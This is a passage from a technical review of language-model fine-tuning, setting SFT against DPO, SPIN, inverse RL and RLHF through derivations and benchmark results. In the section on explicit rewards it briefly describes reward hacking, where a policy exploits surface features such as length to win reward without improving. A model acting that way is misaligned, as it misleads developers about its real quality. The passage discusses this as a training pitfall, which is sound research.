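where f*(t) = max_u ( ut − f(u) ) is called the convex conjugate of f. The inner maximisation is RLHF, and its best value is β log Z(x). Wang and colleagues choose total variation as the divergence and take its conjugate to be f*(t) = t, so the quantity in braces becomes β log Z(x) − E_y∼π_E [ r ]. Replacing r with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x) removes Z(x) and leaves

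−β E_y∼π_E [ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

Minimising this objective is the same as ordinary SFT. The objective still includes a term for the reference policy, but training cannot change that term, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT learns an implicit reward, as DPO does, but lacks the penalty that should keep the model near its starting point.

One step in this derivation takes the conjugate of total variation to be t, which is true only for t between −1/2 and 1/2. Wang and colleagues' proof keeps the resulting restriction on the reward for several lines and then drops it. If the restriction is kept, the rewards of two responses to the same prompt can differ by at most 1 at the optimum, so training can change their relative odds by a factor of at most e^(1/β).

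Suppose that, for the email to the professor, experts answer politely 60% of the time and the reference policy 20%. The SFT optimum is 60% for any β. The original objective has the same optimum only if β is below about 0.56. With β = 1, its best policy is polite 40% of the time, and with β = 2 only 29%. The equivalence therefore holds only when the penalty is too weak to change the optimum. With a finite set of demonstrations, it fails for every positive β, because the exact SFT optimum gives zero probability to all responses outside the set.

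The broader conclusion that fine-tuning learns an implicit reward is also less informative than it sounds. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so a model fine-tuned on terrible advice would have learned one too.

### A lower learning rate before DPO

Wang and colleagues recommend a lower learning rate for SFT, since smaller training steps might keep the model near the base model if nothing in the SFT loss does. This advice does not depend on their derivation. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations, and then applied DPO with unchanged settings. They reduced the SFT learning rate from the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama. They also tried two SFT losses derived from the χ² and squared Hellinger divergences, in which the reference policy does affect the gradient. The table gives win rates (%)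 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

| Model | Usual learning rate | Lower learning rate | χ² loss | Hellinger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SFT | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Mistral, SFT then DPO | 15.6 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.6 |
| Llama, SFT | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 17.3 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 19.6 |

The lower learning rate made little difference to the SFT models, but after DPO it raised Mistral's win rate by almost 6 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate of about 20% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. Sampling noise could explain Llama's gain and the further gains from the other losses, but Mistral's gain is too large for that. The other losses produced slightly weaker SFT models than the standard loss did at the lower rate, which suggests that the best SFT model is not always the best starting point for DPO.

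The missing-penalty explanation is less certain. The baselines were public models trained by another team, so other details of training may have differed. Wang and colleagues did not report how far each model had moved from the base model, and a lower learning rate could also help by reducing overfitting. The lower rate did not always help. When they replaced DPO with SimPO, a related method that needs no reference policy, it reduced Mistral's score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 22.6 to 14.9.

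In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues split the data into four parts and alternated between SFT and DPO. The first three rounds of DPO produced win rates of 8%, 12% and 13%, but the SFT round after each brought the model back to about 5%. The fourth round of DPO brought no improvement. They take this as a sign that the two objectives conflict. It may also mean that imitating UltraChat leads to a win rate of about 5% however good the model was before, in which case the demonstrations would be partly responsible for the drops.

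### SPIN

SPIN, the method that applies a DPO-type loss to demonstrations, needs no separate reward model. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from an SFT model and train in rounds. With π_t as the model at the start of a round, the demonstration y as the chosen response and the model's own answer y′ as the rejected one, the loss is

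L_SPIN(π) = E [ log( 1 + e^(−m) ) ], where m = β log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − β log( π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) )

In SPIN, the model from each round generates the rejected responses for the next, and training can't improve the model further once its responses are indistinguishable from the demonstrations. SPIN therefore trains the model to match the demonstrations, whereas RLHF can train it to exceed them.

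One of Chen and colleagues' example pairs is about commuting in Southampton. The demonstration contains a disclaimer about having no current data and a suggestion that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The model's response contains the claim that 55% of commuters use cars. SFT would only make the cautious answer more likely, while SPIN also uses the confident statistic as an example of what to avoid.

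Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat, reusing 50,000 of the same conversations. The model's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Its score on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. These results were comparable to those of a model trained with DPO on 62,000 additional preference pairs. More SFT on the original data brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the scores. This is good evidence that the model could still learn from the demonstrations after the first round of SFT.

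### When SPIN reduces to SFT

Swamy and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, the rejected responses in SPIN make no difference at all. They replace the logistic loss with a linear one, so that the loss is simply −m, and they sample y′ from the policy as it is being trained. Leaving aside the constant β, the expected gradient is then

SFT gradient + E_y′∼π [ ∇ log π(y′|x) ]

The extra term is always zero:

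Σ_y′ π(y′|x) ∇ log π(y′|x) = Σ_y′ ∇π(y′|x) = ∇ Σ_y′ π(y′|x) = ∇1 = 0

Suppose a policy answers the email politely 20% of the time and curtly otherwise, and has a single adjustable score for politeness. A small increase in the score raises the log-probability of the polite answer at a rate of 0.8 and lowers that of the curt answer at a rate of 0.2. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the rate of change is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. Pushing down random samples from the policy therefore has no net effect on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

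The theorem does not cover SPIN as Chen and colleagues use it. They considered a linear loss but decided against it because it has no lower bound. The rejected responses come from the frozen model π_t, so training could lower their probability indefinitely. With the logistic loss, only the first step of each round has the same expected direction as SFT, because every margin m is then zero and all pairs carry equal weight. After that step, the cancellation is no longer exact, because pairs that the model already separates well count for less and the rejected responses come from an increasingly outdated version of the model.

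Where SPIN leads then depends on β. If the policy can take any form and each round reaches its exact optimum, minimising the logistic loss gives

π_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · ( π_E(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^(1/β)

With β = 1, a single round reaches the experts' distribution, which is also SFT's target. With a smaller β, it overshoots. If experts are polite 60% of the time and the model 20%, a round with β = 0.5 makes the model polite 90% of the time, and the next round takes it back to 20%. Later rounds would keep alternating between these values, and with an even smaller β the swings would grow. Real training stops well short of each optimum, so some overshoot may compensate for incomplete SFT. But the formula suggests that SPIN's success could depend heavily on β and when training stops.

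### Experiments with explicit rewards

Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with a form of IRL that trains a separate reward model. Both methods started from a Mistral 7B model trained by SFT on UltraChat and used UltraChat's demonstrations.

| Model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 5.37 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.16 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 3.29 |
| IRL, one round | 6.33 |
| IRL, two rounds | 6.60 |

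After one round, SPIN and IRL differ by only 0.17 points on 80 questions, which is too little to establish a winner. IRL leads clearly after two rounds, but mostly because SPIN's score collapsed. Chen and colleagues found that SPIN kept improving over successive rounds, so the collapse may be due more to the settings than to the method. Overshooting could cause such a collapse, though the scores alone cannot confirm it. Both methods improved on the SFT model after one round, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that SFT had not made full use of the demonstrations.

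Demonstrations can also help to train a reward model alongside ordinary preference pairs. Zeng and colleagues added UltraChat demonstrations to a preference dataset as the preferred responses, with a model's own answers as the rejected ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 71.2% to 72.6%. Almost all of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on difficult chat prompts fell by about a percentage point.

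However, an explicit reward model trained on demonstrations to distinguish expert text from model text may rely on any difference between them, such as length or a common opening phrase. The policy can then get a high reward by copying that feature without improving in substance. Sun and van der Schaar give reward hacking as one reason the straightforward approach may fail, and they describe adversarial training as unstable and computationally demanding. They instead propose a specially designed reward model and report strong performance on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset.

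*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can learn both a reward and a policy from a fixed set of demonstrations, without adversarial training or generating new text. Zeng and colleagues, who include Wulfmeier, report that it maintains the variety of the model's output while maximising task performance. If this holds up, improving on SFT does not require fresh samples. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) also finds that learning a reward from human demonstrations improves on SFT.

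More recent methods differ mainly in how they use the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) trains the policy with GRPO and adjusts the strength of optimisation to the difficulty of each task, which it estimates partly from the gap in reward between responses.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) instead simplifies the reward. Its method, PARED, describes each response by a small set of features, and a lightweight discriminator learns how demonstrations differ from the policy's samples in those features. This makes the reward easier to interpret. It also restricts the reward to a simple form, which is one way IRL can differ from SFT even at its optimum.

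The PARED paper reports improvements from using the reward to choose among a model's samples and from using it for on-policy reinforcement learning. PARED helped both a base model and a model that had already been through SFT. The second result suggests that imitation alone had missed something in the demonstrations. But the choice of features also adds information about what matters in a response, so the improvement may not come from the demonstrations alone.

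## What part do priors in the model and the data play?

A model trained on preferences can inherit tendencies from both the reference policy π_ref and the distribution μ(y|x) from which the training responses come. Those responses may be written by people or sampled from another model or the reference policy itself. Both π_ref and μ act as priors, because they make some responses more likely than others before any judge has expressed a preference. They coincide when developers sample their pairs from the reference policy, and may differ greatly when developers reuse a public dataset. SFT and preference optimisation treat the two priors differently, which accounts for part of the gap between the two methods.

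### The reference policy as a Bayesian prior

Bayes' rule updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the RLHF optimum has this form. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. In the example of the student's email, the prior odds of a polite answer were 1 to 4. A reward gap of 2 with β = 1 multiplies them by e² ≈ 7.4, which gives odds of 1.85 to 1, or a probability of about 65%.

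A likelihood is normally the probability of an observation, which here can be a judge's approval. Suppose the judge looks at samples from the reference policy and approves each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The approved samples follow π* exactly, so filtering could produce the same text as ideal RLHF without any training, though it would discard many samples. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering and RLHF as two ways to solve the same inference problem. RLHF is the variational method, which searches for the closest distribution to π* that the network can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for language-model agents and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference in general.

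Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning, however, work well. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence. The first half of this argument needs qualifying, because the reward can overwhelm the prior almost completely when β is very small, as the section on divergences showed.

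RLHF also differs from ordinary Bayesian updating, in which more observations make the evidence stronger. More preference labels make the estimate of r more accurate, but developers still choose β by hand, and β determines how far a given reward shifts the odds. Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian account offers little help with such choices. It also doesn't explain why the average reward in RLHF training has been observed to grow roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. Some of the prior's influence may therefore come from short training.

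### Three responses and two losses

The other prior, μ, matters most for winners-only fine-tuning. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with probabilities μ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and rewards r = (0, 1, 2), so the best response is the rarest. Developers draw two responses independently from μ, and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks one. The best response wins with probability 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.81. By the earlier formula for the distribution of winners, it makes up 2 × 0.1 × 0.81 ≈ 16% of them. Winners-only fine-tuning trains the model towards this distribution, in which no response can be more than twice as likely as under μ.

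For a given pair, however, the judge's choice depends only on the two rewards, so the best response beats the worst 88% of the time, no matter how rarely the source produces it. DPO fits these choices. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's ideal solution depends on the reference policy, the judge's preferences and β, but not on μ. The table gives the results for pairs drawn from the reference policy (π_ref = μ).

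| Policy | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Winners-only fine-tuning | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Ideal DPO, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Ideal DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

After winners-only fine-tuning, the model still gives the worst response more than half the time, mainly because the source did so. DPO also starts from a prior that favours the worst response, but β controls how far the judge's preferences can override it. With β = 3, ideal DPO would do no better than winners-only fine-tuning, with response probabilities of about (0.60, 0.24, 0.17).

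These figures rest on the strong assumptions that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the dataset contains every pair in unlimited numbers, the policy can take any form, and training reaches the exact minimum of each loss. Kim and colleagues note that limited capacity and imperfect optimisation often keep DPO from reaching its ideal solution. Still, the figures' direction agrees with experiments. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that supervised objectives such as winners-only fine-tuning could not effectively move probability from low-reward to high-reward responses, and Rafailov and colleagues saw no significant gain from winners-only fine-tuning in summarisation.

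The limit of two comes from choosing between two candidates, not from the SFT loss. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied generators that retrain on outputs their users have picked, for instance from the four images that Midjourney offers for each prompt. They assume that a user picks among K candidates with probabilities proportional to e^r. One round of retraining can then multiply the probability of a response by up to K. In the example, the best response would reach 23% with four candidates and approach 37% as K grows without limit, which matches the result under ideal DPO with β = 1.

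Repeating the procedure has the same effect as lowering β. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds with very large K are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t, much like a Bayesian update applied t times with the same evidence. Even with only two candidates, three rounds of fresh pairs from the latest model would bring the best response to 37%. If the rounds continue forever, only the highest-reward responses remain, and the original prior determines only how often each appears. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to users whose tastes change as they see the model's output, so the rewards also change between rounds.

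Winners-only fine-tuning can also outperform DPO. If the reference policy stays at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) but the training responses come from a better model that gives all three equally often, the winners follow (0.20, 0.33, 0.47). Ideal DPO with β = 1 still gives the best response only 37% of the time, because it uses the reference policy's prior rather than the better model's. Developers can combine the two methods by fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues did for dialogue. In the example, this would raise the best response's share to 76%.

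### When the choice of pairs affects DPO

DPO's ideal solution does not depend on μ because a fully flexible policy can fit every comparison at once. A less flexible policy cannot, and Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that its fit favours the pairs that occur most often. DPO minimises the KL divergence between the judge's true choice probabilities and those the policy implies, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons.

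They give an example with three equally likely responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and assigns probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns that the first is better and raises θ. With β = 1, the probabilities end up near (0.67, 0.09, 0.24). The second response, which is the best, becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85, even though the labels reflect the true rewards. If nearly all the comparisons were between the first and second responses, the probability of the second would rise to 51%. Ideal RLHF with the true reward cannot lower the average reward, because it could always leave the policy unchanged. A language model is far more flexible than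 this policy, so the example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't indicate how common it is.

The source of the responses also matters if no judge compares them. Developers often label a stronger model's answer as chosen and their own model's answer as rejected. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive the optimum for data in which the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l. It reweights the reference policy using the ratio π_w/π_l, and has the same form as the optimum that Haldar and colleagues found for BCO and KLDO. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy and β = 1, the optimum is π_w, the target of SFT on the chosen responses, as in SPIN. These labels record which model wrote each response, so DPO copies the stronger model's prior much as SFT would.

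DPO has no direct signal to raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the preference pairs, whoever labels them. Pan and colleagues state as a theorem that the probability of such a response does not change during training. In a real network it can still change, because responses share parameters and their probabilities must add up to 1.

A prior can enter through the judge as well. According to evidence that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews, annotators tend to favour text that base models find likely, even among equally correct responses. Suppose that this bias adds α log π_ref(y|x) to the reward, and that the base model and reference policy agree. The RLHF optimum then becomes

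π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

The prior now counts more than once. If three equally good responses have prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and α equals β, training moves the policy to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because even a perfectly estimated reward would contain the bias.

### Responses that the model would almost never give

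Reweighting is of limited use when the reference policy almost never produces a good response. If the reference policy answers politely once in a million attempts, a reward gap of 2 with β = 1 raises this to about seven in a million. A small enough β could in theory make the polite answer common, but reinforcement learning reinforces only the responses it samples, and at first it would almost never sample a polite one.

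Suppose a policy has one adjustable score for the good response, which has probability π. If the good response earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward rises with that score at a rate of π(1 − π), or about one millionth here. The log-probability of a demonstration of the good response rises at a rate of 1 − π, which is almost 1. These rates measure the training signal, so as the response gets rarer, the average signal weakens in reinforcement learning and strengthens in SFT. DPO also has a strong signal if a pair contains the response, but its ideal solution still multiplies a tiny probability by a limited factor. SFT aims at the expert's distribution wherever the model starts. This is the strongest argument for demonstrations, and it fits the cold-start problem, in which a few demonstrations made later training much more effective.

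*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from maths, where the reward depends on the final answer rather than on human preferences. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied SFT, reinforcement learning or both to checkpoints saved along the way. With one demonstration per problem, reinforcement learning alone beat SFT on pass@1 for grade-school problems and roughly matched it on pass@8 and pass@32. With all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone did better on pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning with or without prior SFT. The varied demonstrations apparently taught the model ways to reach the answer that it did not find by itself. However, they are expensive, and the researchers consider one solution per problem more realistic.

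### Coverage and the coverage principle

Coverage is the degree to which a model or dataset gives non-negligible probability to the good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a coverage profile for a model π relative to π_D, the distribution behind its training data:

Cov_N(π_D‖π) = P_(y∼π_D) [ π_D(y|x) / π(y|x) ≥ N ]

One measure of coverage is the share of the data distribution made up of answers that the model produces at least N times less often than they occur in the data, so a low value means good coverage. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio and can rank models differently. Suppose the data contain answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. One model gives A 3% of the time, B 2% of the time, and nonsense otherwise. Another gives A 59.9% of the time and B 0.1%.

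| Model | KL from the data | Cov_100 | Chance of at least one B in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3%, B 2% | 3.0 | 0 | 87% |
| A 59.9%, B 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 10% |

The model with the lower KL divergence is much more useful for everyday answers, but the other is a better starting point for a task that calls for B.

For tasks with a reward of 0 or 1, Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. This method draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They describe the role of coverage in reinforcement learning as less well understood.

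According to the coverage principle, next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage even when the KL divergence stays large. The divergence over a whole response typically grows with the response's length. Based on the divergence alone, coming within ε of the achievable reward would take about exp(KL/ε) samples, which is roughly 10¹³ for a divergence of 3 and ε = 0.1. Analysing coverage directly gives bounds that do not worsen with length in this way.

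A biased coin shows how KL divergence and coverage can differ. If the coin lands heads once in 1,000 flips and the training data happen to contain no heads, the fitted model gives heads a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of outcomes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on finding paths through graphs, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length while coverage stayed the same. During training, KL divergence kept improving even when coverage got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best one for repeated sampling.

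The theory assumes that the training data contain good responses reasonably often and that some model in the class can match the data distribution. It applies to pretraining and, with caveats, to SFT. It does not cover learning from comparisons. A later section discusses the additional problems that coverage raises there for offline methods.

### Changing the starting probability on purpose

A base model's ability often correlates with its results after reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues, for example, found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher one afterwards. But better base models may also differ in many other ways. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship more directly by changing the starting probability.

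Their first task was to produce one particular film quotation. They used SFT to make the quotation more likely in one version of each model, and trained another version in the opposite direction to suppress it. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the complete quotation and penalising length. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

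| Model | Raised beforehand | Left alone | Lowered beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The quotation's starting probability mattered more than the size of the model. The smallest model learned the quotation from a starting probability of 8%, while the largest never learned it from zero. The suppressed versions are weaker evidence, because training a model to avoid a text may damage it in other ways, but Qwen3-8B failed in the same way without that training.

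Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%. When another language model also gave credit for five intermediate steps, the success rate reached 92.2%, higher than the 86.7% of the version that had first learned the answer through SFT. Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that was nearly absent from the base model if the reward is detailed and accurate enough. That seems right, but the five steps came from a known solution, so the reward gave the model some of the information that a demonstration would have provided. The model was also tested on the same problem it was trained on.

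Both tasks had checkable answers, but training on preferences may depend less on what the model can already do. A judge can pick the better of two poor responses, and a reward model can give them different scores, so the model can improve before it has produced a single good response. The reward model's scores act like partial credit, provided that they are accurate for poor responses.

Clay and colleagues also gave models random rewards, which contain no information about quality. The ideal posterior would then equal the prior, but training still changed the models. After training on 100 maths prompts, an OLMo 3 SFT model became more certain of its answers, while its score on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%. A Qwen model trained on a similarly narrow set improved at maths. According to the researchers, training on a narrow set reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, which helps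 only if it tends to be right. This explanation is incomplete, because the OLMo model had been right on 86% of the GSM8K problems.

### TailSFT and PriFT

If coverage determines what reinforcement learning can achieve, the SFT model with the lowest loss may not be the best starting point. Ordinary SFT keeps raising the probability of responses that the model has already learned, which can take probability away from other useful ones. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid this. It records the loss on every demonstration before training. At each step, it skips the demonstrations in the batch whose loss has fallen the most since training began, and trains on the rest.

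They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, again with checkable answers. Pass@16 rose from 74.7% to 78.8% on MBPP+, a set of programming tasks, and from 66.4% to 69.2% on the hardest problems in a version of MATH. It barely changed on a third test, OMEGA-500. The largest gains were 16.8 points in programming and 3.1 in maths. The method sometimes made single attempts worse, and pass@1 on MBPP+ fell by 1.7 points. But after GRPO, models that started from TailSFT scored up to 3.9 points higher on pass@1 than those that started from ordinary SFT. A developer who intends to stop after SFT therefore has less reason to use TailSFT.

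*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) also uses the initial model as a reference, but mainly to preserve that model's existing knowledge. Its simplest version multiplies the loss on each demonstrated token by the probability the frozen pretrained model gave that token, so less likely tokens count less. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole responses and recommends demonstrations close to what the pretrained model would write.

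Earlier methods calculated each token's weight from the model being trained, and Wang and colleagues found that this creates a feedback loop. Tokens the model initially favours receive larger updates, become more likely and then receive even larger weights. Calculating the weights from the frozen model instead raised pass@16 by 14.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After subsequent reinforcement learning, PriFT models were up to 9.6 points more accurate, averaged over 16 attempts, than models that started from other kinds of SFT. The tests covered maths, programming and medical questions, so they do not establish whether PriFT also helps before preference training.

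One of their own experiments complicates the explanation. They trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 medical questions and compared several ways of choosing tokens with the frozen model.

| Training | Average accuracy on medical tests |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | 33.4% |
| Tokens weighted by pretrained probability | 35.8% |
| Only the most probable half of the tokens | 30.6% |
| Only the least probable half of the tokens | 35.7% |

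The model trained on the most probable half of the tokens scored below the untrained model, while the one trained on the least probable half did almost as well as with PriFT's weighting. This suggests that the tokens that best fit the prior are not the most useful ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that probability weighting can overemphasise easy tokens and suppress important ones in specialised fields. They therefore offer a second version, which selects tokens by their rank in the pretrained distribution, measured by cumulative probability. Demonstrations are useful mainly because they can contain something the model would not have written, and a weight of 0.01 removes most of that benefit.

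## What do rejected responses add?

The chosen response in a preference pair could serve as a demonstration on its own. Using the rejected one too requires about twice as much text, which is worthwhile only if the model learns something extra from it. The gradient of the DPO loss, which Rafailov and colleagues derived in 2023, shows what the model could learn from the rejected response.

### Two pushes and a weight

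For a single example, SFT moves the model's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(y_w|x)

which makes the chosen response more likely. DPO moves them in the direction

β · w · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ], where w = σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) )

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen response, as in SFT, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. The weight w is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ranking. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy. It falls to 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is 2 lower. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs the policy has not yet learned. SFT has no such weight, although its gradient also shrinks as the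 probability of a demonstration approaches 1.

The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so a pair that the reference policy already ranked correctly still starts at 0.5. It can also fade slowly. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 2 requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or almost 500 million. (This is less extreme than it sounds, because raising the probability of every token in a 200-token response by about 10% is enough.)

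### A direction instead of a target

A simple model helps to show what the second push changes. Suppose that a policy describes each response by a list of features φ(y), such as its length, politeness and number of headings, and gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(y)). Then

∇ log π(y|x) = φ(y) − E_π[φ]

where E_π[φ] is the average of the features over the policy's own responses. The SFT direction is φ(y_w) − E_π[φ], the difference between the chosen response and what the model usually writes. In the DPO direction the average cancels, which leaves β · w · [ φ(y_w) − φ(y_l) ].

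Features that both responses share also cancel. If both replies to the professor begin with "Dear Professor", DPO doesn't push the model to use that greeting more or less often, whereas SFT would make it more common if the model rarely used it. Accidental differences between the responses tend to average out over many pairs, while consistent ones add up, even those unrelated to quality, such as length.

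SFT and DPO can even move a model in opposite directions. If the chosen response is worse than the model's usual output but better than the rejected response, SFT makes the model worse and DPO makes it better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model, wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. The researchers trained it on responses with fewer headings, and on some with more.

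| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

DPO turned a preference for three headings over two into a model that made almost every word a heading. This confirms that the model learned from the difference between the responses, but it also shows the danger. A demonstration gives the model something to match, while a comparison only indicates which way to go, and nothing in these pairs indicated where to stop. (SFT on nine headings overshot as well, though by much less.)

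### Training a strong model on weak responses

Geng and colleagues then tested whether the same holds for general quality. They took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with responses from many models, and removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They trained two Llama models on what remained, either by SFT on the chosen responses or by DPO on the pairs. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks.

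| Training | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

DPO's gains are small, but SFT on the same chosen responses lowered the larger model's score by almost eight points. Adding the rejected responses made the training data slightly useful instead of harmful.

The gains were larger in a more realistic setting. Geng and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For about 265,000 prompts, they labelled a small model's response as chosen and the response of an even smaller model from the same family as rejected. They used no judge to label the pairs, but GPT-4o's later judgements matched 80.5% of the labels in the best dataset. The original Tülu 3 preference data had required responses from models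 with up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu 3 8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various, mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs matched the original data, but Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only on average. It scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the SFT model's 31.2, so the rise to 42.6 after DPO may be ordinary learning from a stronger model. That explanation fits instruction following less well. On IFEval, a test of precise instructions, Qwen scored 64.0 and the SFT model 71.3, yet DPO on Qwen's responses raised the score to 78.6. About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1 even though Qwen scored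 only 17.8.

These results also help to explain why performance fell when the developers of Olmo 3 continued SFT on another model's responses, but rose when they paired the same kind of responses with worse ones. If the SFT model already writes about as well as the demonstrations, it has little left to learn by imitating them, but it can still improve by learning from the contrast between better and worse responses.

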